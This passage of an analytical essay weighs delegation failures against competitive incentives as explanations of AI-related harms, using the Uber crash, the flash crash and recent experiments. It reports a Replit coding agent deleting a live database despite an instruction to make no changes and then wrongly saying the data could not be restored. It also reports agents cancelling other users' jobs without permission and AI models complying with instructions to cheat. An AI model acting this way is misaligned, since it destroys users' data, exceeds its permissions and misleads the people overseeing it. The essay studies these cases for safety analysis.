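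The theorem can't reflect this benefit because it uses the worst outcome that mistakes could lead to, so the term for incompetence is never negative. Each term is an upper limit on the loss from one kind of failure, and adding the terms doesn't give the actual loss. Removing a term also doesn't show how much fixing that failure would reduce the loss.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the measures on small, randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They varied one measure at a time and kept the other three at 0.9. The principals did better as any of the four improved, and alignment mattered more than capability. The researchers attributed this difference to how easy it is to coordinate in small games, so the result is weak evidence about which would matter more in a timber market.

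Applying the measures to a real market would also take a lot of information. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate from a sample of outcomes and payoffs. Capability was much harder, because estimating it requires comparing what the agents achieved with what they could have achieved, and observing them both alone and together. After a timber panic, investigators would usually have records of only one course of events, in which all the agents acted together.

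### Is a cooperation failure the same as competition?

Control failures correspond only partly to the delegation account, and cooperation failures only partly to the incentive account. The best match is between competition and low collective alignment. When agents are loyal, conflicts between them reflect conflicts between their principals, such as two firms that want the same timber.

But agents can also fail to cooperate when nobody is competing. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and both swerve to the same side. They each want to pass safely, but they have no way to agree on who goes left. Sourbut and colleagues would count this as a lack of collective capability. The incentive account adds little here, but the delegation account explains the failure well, because Critch and Krueger include in it the problem of instructing many agents to work together.

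Some effects of competition, on the other hand, look like control failures. Uber's engineers switched off the emergency brake before the test car set out. A delegation game would represent the result as a car that was bad at avoiding pedestrians. It would leave out the pressure on the engineers, because the game begins after people have built and chosen their agents. It would also leave out the pedestrian, because it includes only the principals' payoffs. In the submarine example, humans may make all the decisions, so there may be no delegation to measure.

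Rules and institutions are also hard to classify. Suppose a regulator fines firms whose agents order timber early. One analyst might treat the fine as a change in payoffs that brings the agents' interests closer together. Another might treat it as an institution that helps the agents cooperate, and so as part of their collective capability. They would attribute the same improvement in the timber market to different causes.

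### When a disloyal agent is the best choice

Sourbut and colleagues proved that their four measures are independent, meaning any three can stay fixed while the fourth takes any value. The proof concerns which games are possible. In a real market, changing one measure may well change another, especially if principals choose their agents with their rivals in mind. Sourbut and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside.

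Economists call it strategic delegation. John Vickers wrote about it in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) analysed how the owners of competing firms would choose to pay their managers. The managers in the model are human, but the mathematics depends only on what they try to achieve.

Suppose two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The first customer would pay 30 more than it costs to make a unit, and every unit sold lowers the price by 1. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 10 units. The price is then 10 above cost, so each firm earns 100.

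One owner now pays her manager partly for sales. Fershtman and Judd show that this makes him behave as if costs were lower than they are. If he treats them as 6 lower, he makes 14 units. The rival's manager knows this and expects the price to fall, so he cuts production to 8. The price is then 8 above cost, and the first firm earns 112 while its rival earns 64.

The rival's owner can do the same. The table gives the first firm's profit, followed by its rival's.

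| | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager acts as if costs were 6 lower |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm's manager maximises profit** | 100 and 100 | 64 and 112 |
| **First firm's manager acts as if costs were 6 lower** | 112 and 64 | 72 and 72 |

Each owner earns more with the manager who underestimates costs, whatever the rival does. So both appoint one, each firm makes 12 units, and each earns 72. Neither owner could then gain by making her manager more or less aggressive.

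Competition makes a misaligned manager the best choice for each owner in a delegation game. The managers would have low individual alignment, which suggests a control failure, even though the owners misaligned them deliberately and only because they had a rival. Fershtman and Judd found that an owner without competitors would tell her manager to maximise profit, and that the distortion also disappears as the number of firms becomes very large. The loss also depends on delegation, because each owner would have earned 100 if the owners had decided for themselves how much to produce.

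Critch argued that competition weakens alignment because boards find supervision too slow. In this example, the owners would still prefer managers who don't share their aims even if supervision took no time or money.

The first owner gains this advantage only if the rival knows that her manager is aggressive. If she kept this secret, the rival would go on making 10 units. Her manager would make 13, the price would be 7 above cost, and she would earn 91, less than with an ordinary manager. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and suggest that managers would learn them by competing repeatedly. A company could publish its AI agent's instructions, but it could also change them overnight, so its rivals might not believe the published version.

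*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) found that in almost every game of the kind it covers, a player can gain from some distortion of its aims, as long as the other players can see it. This is because a small departure from the best choice lowers the player's payoff very little, while the rival's response can raise it much more. If the manager in the example acted as if costs were only 1 lower, the owner would lose 0.25 if the rival didn't notice, but gain about 3 if it did. The paper concludes that competition will not generally eliminate such distortions, even if the most successful players multiply at the expense of the rest.

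The two owners together lose 56, but their customers gain 88 because they buy 24 units instead of 20 and pay 4 less for each. If nobody else is affected, the misaligned managers leave society better off by 32. If production causes pollution, they leave society worse off once the damage exceeds 8 for each of the four extra units. In a model that includes only the principals, the loss is the same in both cases.

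The effect is different when firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices. Each firm wants its rival to charge more, and the rival will if it expects the firm's own price to be high. Fershtman and Judd found that owners in this position choose managers who act as if costs were higher than they are. Both firms earn more than they would with managers who maximised profit, and their customers pay higher prices. This resembles the car that took the wrong road and raised the average, except that here the owners intend the misalignment.

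### Sharing out the loss

In the example with two aggressive managers, each owner earns 28 less than she would if both had profit-maximising managers. This loss would disappear without aggressive managers. It would also disappear without a rival, because the owner would then have no reason to appoint an aggressive manager. By what lawyers call the "but for" test, delegation and competition each account for all of the loss, so their shares add up to 200%.

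Doctors and courts have the same problem when a worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos develops lung cancer. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses figures in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer and no other differences between the groups affect these figures, about 85% of the cancers among workers with both exposures would not have happened without smoking, and about 79% would not have happened without asbestos.

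Luo and colleagues need a rule to get shares that add up to 100%. If only one exposure made a difference to a worker, they assign it all the responsibility, and if both did, they assign half to each. On average, this assigns 51.77% to smoking, 45.57% to asbestos and the remaining 2.66% to neither. These shares depend on the half-and-half rule, which is a judgement about fairness, and a different rule could give different shares from the same data.

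Courts don't always follow such shares when they decide who should pay. Luo and colleagues describe a 2011 case in which asbestos exposure at work had raised a person's risk of mesothelioma, another cancer, by only about 18% above the background level. The UK Supreme Court still assigned full responsibility to that exposure because it had "materially increased the risk".

Some writers doubt that it always makes sense to divide an effect between its causes. Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, quotes an example from the biologist Richard Lewontin. If two people lay bricks, we can compare their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one person prepares the mortar and the other builds the wall with it, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

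The philosopher Elliott Sober concluded that we can ask how much each cause contributed only if the causes work in comparable ways. Gravity and electricity do. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), Sober notes that we can use classical physics to determine which of them contributes more to a particle's acceleration. Northcott argues that working in comparable ways is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing causes' contributions.

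For AI harms, the difference between delegation and incentives seems a smaller problem than their interaction. A handover to an AI agent and a price war are very different, but analysts can measure the effects of both in money lost. They have more trouble dividing the part of the loss that happens only when both causes are present.

The standard way to divide the harm between two causes is the Shapley value, from game theory. According to *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025), it is the only measure with these four properties: the shares add up to the total, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, causes that always make the same difference get the same share, and the shares for two separate losses can be added together.

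Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of furniture makers loses nothing if it delegates well and faces little competition. Poor delegation alone costs it £1 million, and strong competition alone costs it £2 million. Both together cost it £10 million. To find the Shapley value, add the two causes one after the other, in both possible orders, and take the average of what each one adds:

| Order | Added by delegation | Added by incentives |
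|---|---|---|
| Delegation first | £1 million | £9 million |
| Incentives first | £8 million | £2 million |
| **Average** | **£4.5 million** | **£5.5 million** |

Incentives get the larger share, but that doesn't make them the sole cause. The two causes acting separately account for only £3 million of the loss. The other £7 million comes from their combination, which the calculation splits equally between them.

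The shares also don't show how much the firms would save by fixing one of the causes. Better delegation alone would reduce the loss from £10 million to £2 million, saving £8 million rather than its £4.5 million share. Less competition alone would save £9 million. Fixing the second cause would then save only £2 million more if delegation was fixed first, or £1 million more if competition was.

A different group of firms could have the same Shapley values if poor delegation alone cost them £4.5 million, competition alone cost them £5.5 million, and the combination added nothing. Better delegation would then save only £4.5 million, and the firms would have to fix both problems to avoid most of the loss.

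The way people describe the causes even affects which one gets the larger share. Suppose the first group's poor delegation consists of two faults: staff don't understand the agents, and they can't stop them. Neither fault does any damage without the other. If an analyst counts these faults as two causes and competition as a third, the Shapley value assigns about £2.8 million to each fault and £4.3 million to competition. Delegation's share then totals about £5.7 million and overtakes that of incentives, although the firms, their agents and their losses haven't changed.

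## Which incidents can each account explain?

One event can have two correct explanations, because people can ask different questions about it. In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), the philosopher Alan Garfinkel tells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest visits Sutton in prison and asks why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than other places.

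Garfinkel concludes that an explanation accounts for a contrast: why one thing happened rather than another. In another of his examples, a teacher decides before a course starts that exactly one student will get an A, and Mary gets it because she wrote the best essay. Her essay explains why she got the A rather than a classmate, but only the teacher's rule explains why one student got an A rather than five. The essay and the rule don't compete because they account for different contrasts. The claim that Mary got the A because the teacher is her uncle would compete with the explanation about her essay.

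Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit described a related idea in *Program Explanation* (1990) and later papers. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. A particular group of molecules broke the glass, but if they hadn't, others would have broken it a moment later. The heat of the water also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecules were almost certain to break the glass. Jackson and Pettit call the explanation that cites the heat a program explanation.

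The incentive account often works as a program explanation. Competition may make it likely that some company will skip a safety test, no matter which one. Critch had something similar in mind when he called the two kinds of description compatible. But a program explanation of a skipped test is correct only if other companies really would have skipped it if the first had not.

In James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), something is a cause of an outcome if changing it, and nothing else except what follows from that change, would have made the outcome different. A falling barometer doesn't cause the storm that follows, because pushing the needle back up wouldn't prevent the storm. The counterfactual test for structural risk covers only changes to a single actor or AI system, but Woodward's test also allows changes to the situation, such as the number of competitors or the speed of a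 market.

### What happened in the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe blamed competitive pressure for the car's disabled emergency brake. Nine months later, the US National Transportation Safety Board published more complicated findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

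The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle and an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

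Uber's software and Volvo's own emergency brake could each have braked the car, but Uber disabled Volvo's system whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

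Uber's software could also brake, but only up to a limit. If a hazard called for harder braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. If braking within the limit still couldn't prevent a crash, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

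When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Police measurements of the road's grip imply that the car could have stopped in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked at full force immediately. Instead, it hit her at 39 mph.

The driver was the last safeguard. Records show that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was reading a work messaging program on a different phone while the show played on the passenger seat.

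The NTSB called the Uber driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning that people stop paying attention to machines that rarely fail. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two people in each car to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It filmed the drivers but rarely checked the videos, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in less than a year.

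### Do the explanations of the Uber crash compete?

The delegation account explains well why the car hit Herzberg rather than stopping. The software misinterpreted what it detected, Uber had restricted both braking systems, and the company relied on a person to do a job that people do badly. The incentive account can also be right, because it explains something else, namely why Uber tested a car with so few safeguards rather than waiting until it had more.

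The explanations do seem to give competing reasons why the brake was off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe attribute this to competitors and to pressure to impress a new chief executive. The NTSB attributes it to radar interference, conflicting commands and false alarms, and doesn't mention competitors.

Part of this disagreement disappears if we consider the two braking systems separately. Fear of an oversensitive brake would have been a reason to restrict Uber's software, while radar interference is a reason to disable Volvo's system. The worry about false alarms could also be the worry about appearances, since a car that stops hard for a plastic bag looks bad.

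Sudden braking is also dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times. The NTSB doesn't say what caused those collisions, but they suggest a safety reason to avoid sudden stops, apart from any wish to impress people.

Uber's actions afterwards are better evidence for the incentive account. Within nine months, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. It left Volvo's automatic braking on and removed the one-second delay. It reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at 25 mph or less. The technical obstacles were real, but Uber could overcome them fairly quickly once it had a strong reason to.

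Pressure to show progress could plausibly explain why it had not done so earlier, but the NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no experience in safety management. Competition may have produced that culture, or managers may have neglected safety for other reasons. Waymo was more cautious in much the same market, which suggests that competition alone doesn't explain Uber's safety culture.

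The evidence for delegation is much stronger by Woodward's test. Besides Volvo's simulations, Uber ran its own with software from September 2018. In Uber's simulation, the car started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. No one can run a similar test of what would have happened if Uber had no competitors, so the gap in the evidence partly reflects how much easier it is to test braking systems than the effects of competition.

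### Was anyone at fault for Herzberg's death?

In September 2020, prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the case, raises the question of whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly.

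The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

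Only the person nearest the machine went to court, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would suggest. But unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, whose instruments misled them, the driver had a clear view of the road and enough time to react, and she was breaking a rule she knew about.

Uber also seems to have taken less care than others could fairly demand. It knew that people cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its drivers to watch for them, yet it tested software that didn't account for this. It also knew that some drivers used their phones. The crash therefore had at least one culpable actor and probably several. The crash doesn't look structural either, since an attentive driver or a working Volvo brake would probably have prevented it. The case shows how delegation can go wrong and how pressure might contribute, but it is a poor example of a harm that is nobody's fault.

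### The flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a better candidate. When the official report came out, a commissioner at one of the regulators that produced it wrote that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt.

The report was the work of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates its final version to 30 September 2010. The report concentrates on the E-mini, a contract whose value depends on an index of 500 large American companies. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, quote its account of the sequence:

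| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund group begins using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The algorithm sells about 35,000 of them as the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning, and the exchange automatically pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini stabilises and then recovers |
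| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it started, and most shares have recovered |

At its worst, the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down nearly 1,000 points, as CNNMoney (2010) reported.

The fund group had set its algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast that meant selling. This would be sensible if heavy trading always meant plenty of buyers. But many of the buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. When these firms pass a contract between them, every sale adds to the volume, although nobody wants to keep the contract. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the algorithm would go from selling 1,800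 a minute to 5,400.

Most other participants had programs that stopped trading when prices moved too suddenly. According to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021), which summarises the official report, some high-frequency firms carried on because their algorithms still forecast a profit. They absorbed most of the original selling until they reached their limits on losses or holdings, then started selling too. Critch and Krueger warned that a safe way to shut down one agent may be unsafe when many shut down together. Something like this seems to have happened here, because the limits that protected individual firms combined to remove buyers when the market was already short of them.

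### What supports each account of the flash crash

Two comparisons favour the delegation account. The first is with an earlier sale by the same fund group. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the group could have sold the contracts as a single block, handed the sale to a broker or managed it personally. According to the official report, the group had made a sale at least as large within the previous 12 months, combining manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours. On 6 May, the whole sale took about 20 minutes, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported. The seller and the market were the same and the earlier sale was no smaller, but the instructions were different. This is close to the comparison that Woodward's test requires, except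 that 6 May was an unusually volatile day.

The exchange's five-second pause provides the other comparison. It changed nobody's incentives, yet the E-mini stopped falling. This fits the delegation account's prediction that speed matters even when the agents and their goals stay the same. But it is only one event, and some individual shares kept falling for several minutes afterwards.

The incentive account better explains why there were so few buyers. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade during regular hours on 6 May and the three days before. Over those four days, firms that make money by buying from one trader and soon selling to another never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, a small fraction of the 75,000 for sale. No rule required them to keep buying. The high-frequency traders among them followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the previous days.

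The economic theory that Kirilenko and colleagues draw on explains why this could be normal. Standing ready to buy at all times costs money, so firms maintain less capacity than the market would need in a rare rush of selling. Each firm saves money while everyone else bears part of the risk, which is an externality. It would exist even if human traders made every decision.

Competition also rewards speed. The high-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose, which is consistent with fast firms taking advantage of slower firms' outdated offers. If one firm slowed down alone, faster firms would presumably take advantage of it in the same way.

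The fund group's instructions and the speed of the market help explain why prices collapsed in minutes rather than slipping over several hours. Incentives help explain why the market had so little capacity to absorb a large sale, and the two explanations are compatible.

There are competing explanations of the trigger. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) describes an objection from Nanex, a market data company, that the fund group's algorithm waited for buyers to come to it and made most of its sales after prices had hit bottom. The official figures partly support this, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts remained unsold at 2:45. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study that found half of the algorithm's orders were market orders, which take whatever price is available.

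Other researchers put less weight on the fund group. Some found signs of dangerously one-sided trading in the hours beforehand. *Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) cites an estimate that at the peak, 95% of trading was a reaction to other trading. If so, the market may have been unstable enough for something else to set it off.

### Was the flash crash structural?

If the official report is right about the trigger, a different instruction from one seller, the fund group, would probably have prevented the crash that day. Under the counterfactual test, the crash would then not count as structural, even if the fund group behaved reasonably. But much smaller and briefer crashes in individual shares have happened many times without the fund group's involvement. Another sale may therefore have set off a crash eventually, just as other molecules in Jackson and Pettit's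 flask of hot water would have cracked the glass if the first ones hadn't.

*Rock around the Clock* (2014) supports this view with a simulated market of fast and slow traders. The market by itself produced flash crashes, defined as price drops of at least 5% that reversed within 30 minutes. The crashes disappeared when the simulation included only slow traders. This suggests that the mix of traders matters more than any particular sale. But it doesn't show whether delegation or incentives caused the damage, because removing the fast traders removes both their automated decisions and their reasons for trading quickly.

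In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, to push prices down. They alleged that he did this on the day of the flash crash, among others, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. Economists dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash. If they made a real difference, he was partly to blame for it, but his conduct would still not explain why the market was so fragile.

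### Where each account runs out

The incentive account adds little when one person's AI agent fails. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data.

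Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on an app could not reach the real data. This safeguard addresses the failure however many competitors Replit has. Lemkin's instructions did not stop the agent, and he had too little control over it to make up for that.

Someone could still argue that competition led Replit to release its agent before adding the safeguard. That may be true, but it explains a different contrast, and the deletion is not evidence for it. Someone might also be to blame for the deletion, since software companies routinely keep test data and live data separate.

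The delegation account, in turn, does little to explain the submarine example, in which humans decide whether to fight and the AI system does its job correctly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention the loss of privacy that results when AI makes personal data easier to collect, share and sell. Suppose several shops use AI to target discounts, and each buys more and more data about its customers to keep up with the others. Managers choose what data to buy, and the software sorts it accurately. A shop that stops alone loses sales, although all of them might be better off if none had to pay for the data. An off switch or a clearer screen would not help, because the software already does what the managers want.

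The delegation account covers harms that depend on what an AI system does with a task and whether people can understand and correct what it does. These range from one deleted database to a market that falls too fast for anyone to react. The incentive account covers harms that persist after someone replaces the people or repairs the machines, because the same pressure leads others to do the same thing. Many harms fall under both accounts, including the flash crash and possibly the Uber crash.

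### Can either account explain anything at all?

A sceptic could say that both accounts fit every case, because anyone who looks hard enough at a harm will find people with something to gain and a machine whose task someone could have delegated better. Uber was careless because it wanted to impress, and Waymo was careful because it wanted to keep its good name. If incentives explain both, they don't explain why the two companies behaved differently.

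Choosing the contrast beforehand removes much of this flexibility. A supporter of either account must then name a change that would have led to a different outcome, and support that claim with something other than the harm itself. If the question is why the database was deleted rather than left intact, separating the databases would have changed the outcome but removing Replit's competitors would not, so the incentives account fails. The delegation account fails to explain why the submarine example ends in war rather than peace, because better supervision of the software would change little, while hiding the submarines again would change a lot.

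The incentive account explains the Uber crash less well than its supporters might expect. It predicts that a company under less pressure would have kept more safeguards, but the evidence is mainly Uber's decision to put one person in each car so that it could run more cars, and journalists' reports of the engineers' fears.

Counting incidents would not settle which account explains more. People usually record something as an AI incident because an AI system visibly did something wrong, so nearly every recorded case will involve delegation. Investigators also concentrate on causes they can establish. The NTSB, for example, could obtain a simulation of a brake but not of a market without rivals. Investigators may never examine harms that build up gradually across an industry, such as the loss of privacy.

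## What happens when only one of the two causes is changed?

Unlike crash investigators, experimenters can keep everyone's pay the same and change how people hand over a task, or keep the task the same and change what counts as winning. Apparently nobody has yet run an experiment to compare the delegation and incentive accounts. Several recent studies come close, though each changes a little more than intended.

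### The same pay with a vaguer instruction

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task that psychologists have long relied on to measure cheating. Participants watched a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning 1 cent for a reported 1, 2 cents for a 2, and so on up to 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. However they made their reports, an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six could earn 60.

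In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to one of four ways of reporting rolls. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three used a simple program. The first of these three wrote a rule for each of the six numbers. The second picked one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The third set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people chose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost exactly like the people in the first.

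| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through a program, by writing rules | about 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing examples | about 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues predicted that the examples and the dial would reduce honesty, because both let people get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. They did not expect honesty to drop among people who wrote rules, who did have to ask for it explicitly. They also expected the vaguer programs to tempt more people into delegating, but about half delegated regardless of the program.

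The figure for the dial partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so anyone who moved the dial slightly away from it was classed as a partial cheat. The main pattern still held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead.

The delegation account predicts this result, since the money stayed the same and the interface made a large difference. But the interface also changed how cheating felt. Someone who turns a dial can more easily avoid seeing himself as a liar than someone who writes "if the die shows 1, report 6". *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) distinguishes delegation that makes an act psychologically easier from AI that changes which actions are possible and what people earn from them. Köbis and colleagues designed their studies around the first effect.

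The incentive account could explain this result if guilt counted as an incentive, but that would broaden the account considerably, because none of the participants had a competitor. If every feeling about an act counts as an incentive, it is hard to think of a result the account would rule out.

A bigger limitation is that the participants who cheated chose to do so. A person who turns the dial to "maximize profit" has a fair idea of what will follow and is therefore at fault, though the most anyone could gain was 25 cents. The experiment is good evidence that delegation changes behaviour when pay stays the same, but weaker evidence about harms that are nobody's fault.

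In later studies, Köbis and colleagues also changed who received the instructions. Participants wrote to their agents in ordinary language, and some of the agents were people. In the die-roll task, participants asked people to cheat about as often as they asked machines, but the people complied less often. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

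Delegation can make people behave better or worse depending on the task, and the effect doesn't require a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people behave better in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. It also describes an older experiment in which people who chose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give away the least.

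### A team with nothing to compete for

If several AI agents share one goal and have no rivals, competition can't explain why they do worse than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with five of Anthropic's Claude models. For each model, a single agent did a job, and then a team of nine agents running on that model did the same job. In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts, and eight coders wrote one part each.

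One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would give up.

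Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the other two. On another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested a model only alone, or in a team on only one job, would have had little idea how a team would do on another job.

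Srinivasan and colleagues then had an AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it sent sick people home, and to fix it when they did notice. Each coder tended to stick to its own part of the program. Across all five models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team. When the researchers compared runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was about 4 points.

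This is Thompson's problem of many hands, with AI agents in place of people. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The most effective approach was to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis job, the two measures together brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

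The delegation account predicts this kind of result, because Critch and Krueger warned that telling each agent to serve the firm does not coordinate them. The incentive account explains little of it, since the single agent was under the same pressure to save money and gave up less safety.

There are still reasons for caution. Runs in which an agent fixes a problem may differ from other runs in ways nobody measured. On the news job, testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The researchers also treat the single agent's compromise as the right one, though a hospital manager with a fixed budget might disagree.

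### When each agent has its own user

In a market, agents usually serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave several users a shared resource that could not satisfy all of them. In one version, a single AI agent acted for everybody. In another, each user had their own agent, which could message the other agents. Each user's goals were the same in both versions. In Critch and Krueger's terms, this compares multi/single with multi/multi delegation.

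The researchers built 77 scenarios in four settings and usually ran each one 20 times per arrangement. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a night's computing budget. In another, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so someone had to move a routine patient to another day. In a third, programmers had to get their fixes into a shared codebase before a deadline. The table gives the results for two Claude models. For the clinic, the figure is the share of urgent patients for whom both conditions were met: they got an appointment in time, and the displaced patient was rebooked. For the others, it is the result as a share of the best achievable.

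| Shared resource | Opus 5: an agent each | Opus 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: an agent each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |
| Codebase | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or made a booking together, and one person had a special request, such as only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

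Both accounts predict that separate agents will do worse, the delegation account because more systems are harder to coordinate, and the incentive account because agents that work for different parties will compete for whatever is scarce. To tell the accounts apart, we need to look at how the teams failed.

The agents mostly didn't fight over their shared computing budget. As the groups sharing it grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Some models from other developers did cancel or shrink other users' jobs without permission several times per run, but the runs where this happened usually had better overall results than the runs where it didn't. Competition over the budget therefore doesn't seem to explain why so much of its value was wasted.

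Better instructions also helped a lot. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent not to make an urgent patient settle for an alternative, to act on information from relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's rate, even though each agent still served its own patient.

In the group orders, a colleague had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often had not received it in time. The researchers reran the failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With this rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it.

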